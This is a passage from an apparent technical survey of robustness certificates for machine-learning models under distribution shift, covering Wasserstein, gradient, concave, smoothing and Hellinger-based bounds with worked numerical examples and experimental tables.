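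1 − e^(−bN)·(4/δ)^m

Here m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of examples. The space must be compact, and δ is smaller than ε. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it is vacuous unless b is greater than m·log(4/δ)/N.

Their experiments are far from meeting this condition. With b = 0.1, N = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, m can be at most about 900. But m would be 2^26, or about 67 million, even if two balls were enough for each of the roughly 26 independent ways in which CIFAR-10 images vary. Liu and colleagues use that low dimension to argue that m is manageable. They also train on an approximation of the worst-case loss, since the exact value is intractable. The results below therefore come from testing against attacks and are not certified.

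The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, under a 10-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255. Bui and colleagues' adaptive-penalty method adjusts γ during training to reach a chosen average distance.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 |
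| Adaptive penalty | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 |
| Holistic robust | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% | 3.9 |
| SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 |

SR-WDRO had less than half the accuracy drop of standard adversarial training and the highest final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, with a drop of 5.9 points compared with 7.5. On a larger network, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 2.6 points instead of 6.8. Increasing b to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%.

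Early stopping remains a strong alternative to SR-WDRO. At its best checkpoint, standard adversarial training reaches 52.9% accuracy under attack, which is higher than SR-WDRO's best and more than four points above SR-WDRO's final accuracy. Finding that checkpoint requires held-out data, and if it is chosen on the test set, the reported accuracy is slightly too high.

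## Gradient approximations and concave certificates

The penalty certificate requires a search for the worst perturbation of every training example. A faster method uses only the gradient of the loss at each example, which takes one backward pass through the network. For small shifts, its estimate is close to the worst-case risk but can be lower, so it isn't a certificate. Chu's concave certificate instead uses the largest rise in the loss at every distance and is valid at every radius.

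### The first-order estimate

With fixed labels and a Wasserstein ball of order p > 1, the estimate is

worst-case risk ≈ E_P[ℓ] + r·( E_P[‖∇ℓ‖^q] )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the dual norm measures its length. The second factor is the root mean square of the gradient lengths for a W_2 ball, where q is 2, and their mean for a W_∞ ball, where q is 1. If half the examples have a gradient of length 1 and the other half have one of length 3, the factor is √5 ≈ 2.24 for W_2 and 2 for W_∞, whereas L is at least 3.

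The formula comes from bounding the average rise in loss when the adversary moves each example a short distance m. The loss on each example rises by at most about ‖∇ℓ‖·m, and the distances must satisfy E[m^p] ≤ r^p, so Hölder's inequality limits the average rise to about r times the q-norm average of the gradients. The adversary reaches this limit by making m proportional to ‖∇ℓ‖^(q−1), so under W_2 an example with twice the gradient norm moves twice as far.

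Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues prove in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) that this average is the exact slope of the worst-case risk at r = 0. They assume that p is finite and greater than 1, that P has a finite moment of order p, and that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than ‖x‖^(p−1). They also find that training against a very small shift gains almost nothing, because the best of the models that minimise the ordinary risk has the same worst-case risk as the robustly trained model, up to terms that vanish faster than r.

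Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) derive the same expression in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, where it serves as a training penalty. For a broad class of smooth losses, minimising the worst-case risk over a small ball around the sample is asymptotically the same as minimising the measured loss plus r times the gradient average.

### Why it is not a certificate

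The saturating loss ℓ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 on the real line and is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4. If P puts all its mass at x = −3, the loss there is 0.047 and the slope is only 0.045.

| Radius | Gradient estimate | Exact worst case, W_2 | Exact worst case, W_1 | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 | 0.219 | 0.297 |
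| 3 | 0.183 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.547 |
| 30 | 1.403 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 7.547 |

At a radius of 3, moving all the mass to x = 0 raises the loss to 0.5, almost three times the estimate, because the gradient at −3 doesn't reflect the steeper slope between −3 and 0. At a radius of 30, the estimate is too high because the loss levels off well before that distance.

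The W_1 column shows why the theorem excludes p = 1. A W_1 adversary can move a small amount of mass to the high part of the curve, so the worst-case risk initially rises at a rate of 0.172, nearly four times the slope at the data.

A limit on the curvature of the loss turns the estimate into a certificate. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that for W_2 the estimate is off by at most S·r², where S is the smoothness constant of the previous section, the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance. Adding S·r² therefore gives a valid upper bound. A second-order Taylor expansion shows that half of this is enough:

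worst-case risk ≤ E_P[ℓ] + r·( E_P[‖∇ℓ‖²] )^(1/2) + S·r²/2

For the saturating loss, S is about 0.096, and the corrected bound is 0.141 at r = 1 and 0.616 at r = 3. Both values are tighter than the Lipschitz certificate, but at r = 10 the corrected bound is 5.3, about twice the Lipschitz certificate. Like the penalty certificate, the corrected bound grows with the square of the radius and is infinite for ReLU networks. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion beyond first order. More terms can improve the approximation, but it is a certificate only if the remainder has a proven bound.

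### Accuracy estimates for image classifiers

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, convert the loss estimate into an accuracy estimate. Suppose the average loss is 2.5 on misclassified images and 0.5 on correctly classified ones. Each image that becomes misclassified then adds about 2 to the total loss, so a rise of 0.1 in the mean loss should lower accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

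The argument assumes that, for every shift in the ball, the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified images each move by much less than r. Taken literally, this strong assumption rules out the simplest shift, in which every image moves by r and no prediction changes. Support for the accuracy formula therefore comes mainly from experiments.

Bai and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They estimated a lower bound on the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under attack. When each image could change by up to 1/4 in Euclidean distance, the estimate was 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points below the measured share for all 19 networks listed, as expected of a lower bound. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the estimate for some networks was above the measured share. Accuracy measured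 under an attack can't be below the true worst-case accuracy, so those estimates are certainly not valid lower bounds. Bai and colleagues call their bounds certified but acknowledge that the results are asymptotic. They attribute the failures to the larger radius, at which the loss is no longer close to linear.

The estimate took less than 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. This speed makes the estimate useful for comparing many networks at a small radius.

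The same theory yields an attack that moves some images farther than others, and its strength depends heavily on the loss. With cross-entropy, a W_2 attack of radius 8/255 left average accuracy at 61.3%, because part of the perturbation went to images the networks already misclassified. Using a loss that is zero on those images lowered average accuracy to 45.5%.

### The growth function and its concave majorant

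The gradient gives the slope at each example, and L gives the steepest slope anywhere. Chu works with the whole curve in between. The growth function of a data point zᵢ is the largest rise in loss within distance t of it:

Δᵢ(t) = sup { ℓ(z) − ℓ(zᵢ) : distance(z, zᵢ) ≤ t }

Let Δ_max(t) be the largest of these values over all N data points. The certificate also needs the least concave majorant, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below a given curve. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph. For a W_p ball with finite p, write Δ_max as a function of the transport cost u = t^p, and let C be the least concave majorant of this function. Chu's theorem is

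worst-case risk ≤ E_{P_N}[ℓ] + C(r^p)

The proof resembles that of the Lipschitz bound. Take any Q in the ball around P_N, with a coupling whose average cost is at most r^p. (If no coupling attains the minimum, one can come arbitrarily close.) Moving an example at cost u raises its loss by at most Δ_max(u^(1/p)), which is at most C(u). The average rise is therefore at most E[C(u)]. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

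E[C(u)] ≤ C(E[u]) ≤ C(r^p)

The last step holds because C never decreases. The proof does not require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz, or the inputs to be bounded.

If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then Δ_max(t) ≤ L·t, which is L·u^(1/p) in terms of the cost u. This bound is concave in u, so C lies on or below it and C(r^p) ≤ L·r. The concave certificate is therefore never worse than the Lipschitz certificate, L·r.

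For the saturating loss with all of P at −3, the concave certificate gives exactly the W_1 and W_2 columns of the table above. The certificate is tight for a single data point because the adversary can split the point's mass between two distances to reach any value on the concave envelope.

Chu also proves a lower bound. Give every data point the same budget r^p, and let the adversary move a share (r/t)^p of its mass a distance t. Choosing the best t for each point gives

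worst-case risk ≥ E_{P_N}[ℓ] + average over i of sup_{t ≥ r} (r/t)^p·Δᵢ(t)

Each supremum equals the value at r^p of the least star-shaped majorant of that point's growth function. This majorant is the lowest curve that lies on or above the growth function and whose ratio to u never increases as u grows.

### One point can set the certificate

With several data points, the two bounds can be far apart, as in the earlier example of ten correctly classified points at distances 0.1 to 1.0 from the boundary, with the zero-one loss and r = 0.05.

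| Ball | Lower bound | Exact worst-case error | Concave certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 14.6% | 26.7% | 50% |
| W_2 | 3.9% | 13.75% | 25% |

The zero-one loss has no finite L, so any finite certificate is an improvement. But Δ_max jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.1 because one of the ten points is that close to the boundary, and the certificate treats all ten as if they were that close. If one image out of 10,000 lies 0.001 from the boundary and the rest lie at least 0.1 away, the concave certificate at a W_1 radius of 0.001 is 100%, although the true worst-case error is at most about 1%.

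The dual formula shows where the slack comes from. A concave majorant is the lower envelope of the straight lines above a curve, so Chu's bound can be rewritten as

C(r^p) = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·r^p + max over i of sup_t { Δᵢ(t) − γ·t^p } }

Replacing the maximum over i with an average gives the exact rise in risk. The average is therefore better when a separate growth function can be computed for every data point. The maximum is useful when only one common growth function is available, as is usual for neural networks. Chu uses the average for W_∞ balls.

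### The loss must not outgrow the transport cost

Chu's main example is a regression loss, |y − ⟨x,θ⟩|^a, where ⟨x,θ⟩ is a linear prediction of y. Inputs are unbounded, labels are fixed and θ is not zero. If the current error at a data point has size e, moving the input by t can raise it to e + t·‖θ‖, with ‖θ‖ measured in the dual norm. The growth function is

Δ(t) = (e + t·‖θ‖)^a − e^a

Suppose first that p < a. An adversary who moves a share (r/t)^p of the mass a distance t raises the expected loss by at least

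(r/t)^p·(t·‖θ‖)^a = r^p·‖θ‖^a·t^(a−p)

This grows without limit as t does, so the worst-case risk is infinite for every r > 0. If p ≥ a, the growth function is concave in the cost u = t^p, and the worst-case risk is finite at every radius. The squared loss has a = 2, so its worst-case risk is infinite over a W_1 ball, as in the earlier example, but finite over a W_2 ball.

Gao and colleagues state the same condition for general losses. If a loss grows like the distance to the power a, its worst-case risk is finite only when the order p of the ball is at least a. The hinge and logistic losses grow linearly, so they meet this condition for every p. The exponential loss used in some boosting methods grows faster than any power, so its worst-case risk is infinite for every finite p unless the inputs are bounded.

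Chu proves that, for finite p, the bounds are either finite at every radius or infinite at every positive radius, so shrinking the ball does not make an infinite bound finite. Finiteness depends only on whether the growth function eventually stays below some straight line in the transport cost.

The condition concerns the loss and the distance, not the tails of P. Tails enter through the data points. For the squared loss over a W_2 ball, the concave certificate allows a rise of

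2·E·r·‖θ‖ + r²·‖θ‖²

where E is the largest error in the sample. The exact rise has the same form, with the root mean square error in place of E. Suppose that r·‖θ‖ = 0.1. With 100 errors of size 1, both formulas give 0.21. If one of those errors becomes 100, the exact rise is 2.0 and the certificate allows 20.0. If the errors have a tail index of 3, the largest of N grows roughly like N^(1/3), so the certificate gets looser as the data accumulate even though the mean square error settles down.

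For losses with a below 1, the advantage shifts to the concave certificate. For example, the square root of the error has an infinite slope at zero, so the Lipschitz certificate is infinite, while the concave certificate allows a rise of at most √(r·‖θ‖).

### Scores for the layers of a network

Nobody can compute the exact growth function of a large network, so Chu bounds it one layer at a time. An adversarial score for a layer is a concave, non-decreasing function F such that inputs at most t apart always give outputs at most F(t) apart. There are two rules for combining scores:

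- If one layer follows another, with scores F₁ and then F₂, the pair has the score F₂(F₁(t)).
- If the network multiplies two outputs whose norms are at most M₁ and M₂, the product has the score M₂·F₁(t) + M₁·F₂(t).

If A is the resulting score for the whole loss, the worst-case risk around the sample is at most the measured loss plus A(r), for every order p. The table gives scores for common layers under the Euclidean distance.

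| Layer | Score at distance t | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with norm ν | ν·t | none |
| ReLU | t | none |
| Tanh on n neurons | 2√n·tanh(t/(2√n)) | 2√n |
| Normalising step of LayerNorm, n coordinates | t/√(t²/(4n) + c) | 2√n |
| Softmax | min(t/2, √2) | √2 |
| Attention weights for n tokens | min(b·‖W‖·t, √(2n)) | √(2n) |

The last two rows differ from Chu's paper because its score for softmax, tanh(t/4), is too low. If two classes have equal logits and the logit vector then moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 in the direction that separates them, the probability vector moves by 0.05, twice what tanh(t/4) allows. The value in the table is safe because the slope of softmax never exceeds 1/2 and two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart.

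Chu builds the attention score on the softmax score, so it needs the same correction. Attention computes its weights by applying softmax to each row of XWXᵀ, where the rows of X are the tokens and W is a learned matrix. If the norm of X never exceeds b, a change of size t in X changes XWXᵀ by at most 2b·‖W‖·t, and softmax halves this bound. The product rule then combines the weights with the tokens they average to give the score for the whole layer. Without the limit b, no finite score of this kind exists, which is consistent with the unbounded slope that Kim and colleagues found.

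LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, benefits most. The constant c in its denominator prevents division by zero and is typically about 0.00001, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1/√c ≈ 316. With 768 coordinates and t = 1, the score is 55, because the output has a limited length even though it can change rapidly near zero.

At a given t, the benefit for Tanh shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a layer of n neurons, the score falls 10% below the Lipschitz line only when t reaches about 1.2√n, which is 4.7 for 16 neurons and 37 for 1,000. A network made only of linear and ReLU layers gets no benefit, because its score is the usual product of the layer norms.

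Scores also use the worst starting point anywhere, regardless of the data, so neither outliers nor favourable data change them. For the saturating loss the score is tanh(t/4), which is correct for a single sigmoid. At r = 1 the resulting bound is 0.292, barely below the Lipschitz certificate of 0.297, while the exact W_2 worst case is 0.119. At r = 3 the bound is 0.682 and the Lipschitz certificate is 0.797.

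### Two experiments

In Chu's first experiment, a model predicts the shortest travel time to the centre of Madrid from the two coordinates of a point on the road network. The data are 1,000 random points. The model has two layers of 16 Tanh neurons and uses an absolute-error loss. During training, the Lipschitz certificate, the gradient estimate and the adversarial score all rose as the training loss fell. At radii up to 0.001, the adversarial score stayed below the Lipschitz certificate, and it fluctuated less than the gradient estimate.

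The comparison supports the ordering that the theory predicts, but it uses a very small model with two inputs and a label cost of κ = 0.0001. The label cost is so low that changing the recorded travel times alone can raise the mean error by 10 units at the largest radius. With this κ, the score can be lower than the Lipschitz certificate only if the bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant exceeds 10,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks built to have a small constant.

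The second experiment concerns generalisation. Chu proves an upper bound on how much adversarial training adds to the Rademacher complexity of a class of models, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. The bound has no explicit factor for width or depth, but it includes the product of the layer norms, which can itself grow with depth. To test this, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks, varied the width, depth and image size, and repeated each run ten times.

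The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper. It was larger for images of 14 × 14 pixels than for 56 × 56, and in many cases it followed a concave curve as the attack radius grew. Chu did not compare these gaps with the value of a concave certificate for the same networks. Whether the certificate is tight enough to be useful on an image classifier is still untested.

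## Certificates for smoothed and black-box classifiers

The certificates described so far need information about the network's internals, such as the norms of its layers or the curvature of its loss. Two other methods need only its outputs. One adds random noise to every input, which limits how fast the average accuracy can change as the distribution shifts, for any network. The other measures a shift by how much it changes the probabilities of examples, and needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss.

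### Averaging over noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, replace each input x with a single random draw from a smoothing distribution S(x) around it and run the classifier on that draw. If the smoothing distributions of two inputs overlap heavily, the classifier often receives the same draws for both, so its chance of being right can't differ much between them. The difference is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.

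Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the two inputs are a distance t apart. Along the line that joins them, the two bell curves cross halfway. The event with the largest gap is that the draw falls on the first input's side of the midpoint. Its probability is Φ(t/2σ) under the first distribution and Φ(−t/2σ) under the second, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The total variation distance is therefore

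ψ(t) = Φ(t/2σ) − Φ(−t/2σ) = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1

This function is concave, so the Jensen argument behind Chu's certificate carries it from pairs of inputs to distributions. If labels are fixed and Q lies within a W_1 distance r of P, then

accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(r)

Both accuracies are those of the noisy classifier, which may give different answers to the same image on different runs.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 80% of noisy images correctly. At r = 36/255 ≈ 0.14, ψ(r) is 2Φ(0.282) − 1 ≈ 0.222, so the guaranteed accuracy is 57.8%. It falls to 11.7% at r = 0.5. The steepest slope of ψ is 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ, so with noise the error rate has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6, although the zero-one loss without noise has no finite Lipschitz constant.

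These numbers compare well with networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At the same W_1 radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's published CIFAR-10 scores guarantee an accuracy of 35.4% through the ramp loss. A smoothed network with σ = 0.25 needs to label only 57.6% of noisy images correctly to match this. Doubling σ to 0.5 reduces the penalty from 22.2 to 11.2 percentage points, but the network then has to classify noisier images.

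Estimating the probability p that the noisy prediction is right for each image gives a tighter bound. After a move of length t, this probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits this result to Cohen and colleagues, who treated the problem as a hypothesis test in 2019. Earlier bounds, from differential privacy and Rényi divergence, were looser. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is a plane.

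If p is 0.99 for every image and σ is 0.25, this bound guarantees 96% accuracy when every image moves by at most 0.14. A W_1 ball of that radius limits only the average move, so the adversary can move fewer images farther, and the guarantee falls to about 85%. Kumar and colleagues' method, which subtracts ψ(r), guarantees only 77%, but it needs only one noisy copy of each image, while estimating p takes many.

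### Shifts of colour, brightness and pixels

Kumar and colleagues also add noise to the parameters of an image transformation instead of to the pixels, and measure distance by the size of the parameter change that turns one image into another. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by powers of 2 and rescales the brightest value to 1. The table shows the noise they used at prediction time when comparing the certified and measured accuracy of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

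| Shift | Noise | ψ(r) | Largest loss of accuracy, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian, σ = 10 | 2Φ(r/20) − 1 | 5.6 points if red doubles and green halves |
| Hue | Uniform over all rotations | 0 | None for any rotation |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform from 0 to 12 | r/12 | 8.3 points if the saturation parameter rises by 1 |

For hue, the certified accuracy was 87.9% at every radius. A random rotation over the full circle gives an image and its rotated copy exactly the same distribution, so the rotation can't affect the classifier's output. For colour, Kumar and colleagues similarly kept one randomly chosen channel and set the other two to zero, which gave a constant 87.1%. Gaussian noise with σ = 10 has nearly the same effect, since it multiplies or divides channels by factors of around a thousand and usually leaves one channel dominant.

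These guarantees are strong but cover only a narrow set of shifts, because the distance between two images is infinite if no setting of the transformation turns one into the other. For example, they cover a new camera that tints every image, but not if it also blurs them slightly. The proof for brightness and saturation also requires non-negative parameters.

Smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise gives a certificate that covers small changes of any kind. Kumar and colleagues attacked an unprotected network with the Carlini-Wagner method, changing only the images whose predicted labels could be flipped with the smallest perturbations. At the same average perturbation size, the smoothed network's certified accuracy was far higher than the unprotected network's accuracy under attack. This shows that smoothing helps, but not how close the certified accuracy is to the smoothed network's actual worst-case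 accuracy.

The bound also limits how much accuracy can drop from shifted data to clean data. Some researchers protect personal photographs by adding small perturbations that make a network trained on them fail on clean images. If the average perturbation is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, the smoothed network's accuracy on clean images is at most 20 points below its accuracy on held-out perturbed ones, so this protection can't fully work. But in the experiments, the smoothing noise also lowered accuracy substantially.

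Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the samples presumably repeat images, in which case the stated confidence applies to the test set, not the source distribution. If each of 10,000 independent images is sampled once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points for the source distribution.

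### A bound from the mean and variance of the loss

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, by Weber, Li and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a different distance. If P and Q have densities p and q, the Hellinger distance H is given by

H²(P, Q) = 1 − ∫ √(p·q)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, with mean μ and variance V under P. For every Q within a Hellinger distance r of P,

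E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + 2r(1 − r²)·√((2 − r²)·V) + r²(2 − r²)·( M − μ − V/(M − μ) )

The bound holds when r² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − μ)²/V). It doesn't involve the network's weights, its gradients or the size of its inputs, so the inputs can be heavy-tailed, but the loss must be bounded.

For the error rate, the formula has a simple geometric form. Treat √p and √q as vectors of length 1. Their inner product is 1 − H², which is the cosine of the angle between them. The error rate e is the squared length of the part of √p that lies on misclassified examples, so it equals sin²b for some angle b. Turning the vector by an angle a can increase b by at most a. Therefore

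error rate under Q ≤ sin²(a + b), where cos a = 1 − r² and sin²b = e

The bound is exact if e is positive. The adversary reaches it by raising the weight of every misclassified example by one factor and lowering the weight of every other example by a second factor.

| Error rate under P | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 36.9% | 66.0% |
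| 16% | 21.5% | 27.6% | 55.4% | 82.1% |

The last row is close to the error rate of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. Weber and colleagues certified this network and a BERT model that classifies Yelp reviews, both with 99% confidence, and describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous one of its kind. A non-vacuous result is easy to get, because the formula bounds the error below 100% for any classifier up to r² = 1 − √e, which is r = 0.77 for an error rate of 16%. The more important achievement is that the certificate takes no more computation for a larger network.

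Sampling error matters more for the BERT model, which was tested on only 2,000 reviews. The allowances are 0.036 for the mean loss and 0.073 for its standard deviation. With 50,000 examples, the size of ImageNet's validation set, they are 0.007 and 0.015. For the error rate, it is enough to replace e with its upper confidence limit in the sine formula.

Weber and colleagues checked the bound on 100,000 random class distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. It held with a clear gap, since random class proportions are rarely the worst ones and the Hellinger ball also contains many other shifts. The bound was much tighter on coloured MNIST, which is close to the worst case by design because colour predicts the label perfectly in training and wrongly in testing. If a classifier relies on colour alone and a share s of the data has flipped colours, its error rate is s, and the formula also gives s.

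A related measure, the χ² divergence, is the variance of the ratio q/p under P. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + √(χ²·V)

*Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) states the bound for any loss with a finite mean and variance, including unbounded losses. The bound is useless if the variance is infinite.

The same inequality gives a certificate for smoothed regression. Moving an input by t changes Gaussian noise by a χ² divergence of exp(t²/σ²) − 1. If the model's output has variance C under the noise, its average therefore changes by less than ε as long as

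t < σ·√log(1 + ε²/C)

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives this radius and then improves it with the gradient. For σ = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0.5, the radius is 0.24. The bound on the change is convex in t, so Jensen's inequality can't extend it to a W_1 ball the way it does for ψ.

### Does reweighting produce a robust classifier?

The sine formula depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, so two classifiers with 5% error get the same certificate, and lowering the certificate means lowering the ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for all f-divergences, including the squared Hellinger distance, χ² and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, the worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as the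 ordinary error. Every mistake has a loss of 1, so shifting probability to one mistake raises the error as much as shifting it to another, and only the total probability of mistakes matters.

In practice, engineers train with a smooth loss instead of the error rate, but this doesn't avoid the problem. With an unlimited class of models and one of the usual losses, training against the worst reweighting still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. For binary classifiers of limited capacity, any solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, and the steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. Consistent with this, Zhou and Liu find that for some divergences, with enough data, the robustly trained model's expected loss is close to the best achievable.

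This is an objection to training, and it leaves the certificate valid. It also depends on the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. Hu, Niu and colleagues' remedy is to divide the data into groups, such as classes or places of collection, and let the adversary change only the groups' proportions. For moderate shifts in χ² divergence,

worst-case error = ordinary error + √χ² · (standard deviation of the group error rates)

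When the share of older patients grows from 10% to 50%, as in the earlier hospital example, the χ² divergence is 1.78. The group error rates of 2% and 20% have a standard deviation of 0.054, so the worst-case error is 0.038 + 1.33·0.054 = 11%, which equals the error rate after the shift. An adversary who can reweight individual patients can raise the error to 29% with the same divergence.

Hu, Niu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, five of which appear in the table. The worst case is taken over class proportions within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.5. "Free" training allows any reweighting, while "grouped" training reweights whole classes.

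| Dataset | Error: ordinary | Free | Grouped | Worst case: ordinary | Free | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

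Grouped training lowered the worst-case error on all of the eight datasets except Satimage, but usually raised the ordinary error. It protects only against changes in the chosen groups, so someone has to know in advance which proportions are likely to change.

### What each distance measures

Wasserstein distance depends on how far examples move, while Hellinger distance depends on how much their probabilities change. The same shift can therefore be small by one measure and large by the other.

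| Shift | W_1 | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian readings with standard deviation 1 all rise by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| The same rise, but the standard deviation is 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Cancer rises from 1% to 3%, with the two kinds of scan at least 10 apart | at least 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1% of the mass moves 100 units, to where there was none | 1 | 0.07 |

Hellinger distance suits the rise in cancer cases because it does not depend on how different the two kinds of scan look. If the classifier errs on 5% of healthy patients and 20% of cancer patients, its actual error rate after this shift is 5.45%. The certificate is higher, at 8.9%, because the ball also contains every other reweighting of the same size.

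The second row shows the opposite case, where a tiny shift can completely separate two narrow distributions because Hellinger distance compares the shift with the spread of the data. The Hellinger distance between the sample distribution and any continuous distribution is also 1. Weber and colleagues therefore centre the ball on P and estimate only the mean and variance from the sample.

Changing units or taking logarithms of payment amounts changes the Wasserstein distance but not the Hellinger distance. In the last row, the Hellinger ball allows inputs unlike any in the source, provided they are rare. Under the definitions of Hu, Niu and colleagues and of Zhou and Liu, Kullback-Leibler and χ² balls exclude such inputs. On heavy-tailed data, some divergence balls have an infinite worst-case risk.

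Shifted data can still overlap completely with the source, for example after a change in prevalence or patient mix. Kumar and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they reject divergences for out-of-distribution data, arguing that such data by definition have no overlap with the source. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes a better criticism, that χ² is less effective at capturing changes in covariance. Doubling a Gaussian's variance from 1 to 2 already makes the χ² divergence infinite, while the W_2 distance is only 0.41.

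The choice of distance also complicates comparisons between certificates. In the earlier test on two Gaussian classes, Weber and colleagues' bound was much tighter than the Lipschitz and penalty certificates, and it didn't loosen as the networks grew. But the classes had a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of length 1 gave a Hellinger distance of 0.34. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift would have given a distance of almost 1, and their bound would have been vacuous.

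*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a less favourable test of the Hellinger bound, on recurrent networks and energy data. The bound was valid only over a limited range of shifts. The paper's own bound was tighter within that range and stayed finite at every shift tested. The researchers also had to approximate the data by a mixture of Gaussians to compute the Hellinger distance. Weber and colleagues call estimating this distance from data largely an open problem, and *ODD* (2025) cites the same difficulty as the reason that divergence bounds rarely predict performance on new data directly.

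### Sets that allow both kinds of change

Real shifts often move most examples a little and replace a few altogether. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance describes this with two numbers: Q lies in the set if some coupling moves at most a share s of the mass farther than ε. With s = 0 this is a W_∞ ball, and with ε = 0 it is a total variation ball. The worst-case error is at most

(share of source examples within ε of a mistake) + s

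Any pointwise certificate therefore extends to this set. In the ten-point example, two points lie within 0.25 of the boundary, so the error rate is at most 25% when ε = 0.25 and s = 0.05.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction uses held-out calibration examples to choose the size of these sets, so that they contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To keep this guarantee after a shift, the method raises the score threshold to cover small moves and uses a higher quantile to cover replaced examples. The guarantee is an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still give sets that are too small. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the guarantee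 so that it holds with high probability for the calibration sample actually used.

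## From the sample to the source distribution

The Lipschitz bound holds around any centre. If the centre is the source distribution P, the bound starts from the expected loss under P, which nobody can observe. If the centre is the sample distribution P_N, it starts from the measured loss, but the radius must then cover the distance from P_N to P as well as the shift from P to Q. One way to account for the distance from P_N to P is to make the ball around P_N large enough to contain P. The other is to bound the gap between the measured loss and the expected loss directly, whether or not the ball contains P.

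### The light-tail assumption

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose a ball that contains P with high probability. To find its radius, they assume that P is light-tailed, which in their Assumption 3.3 means that there is an exponent a > 1 such that

E_P[exp(‖x‖^a)] < ∞

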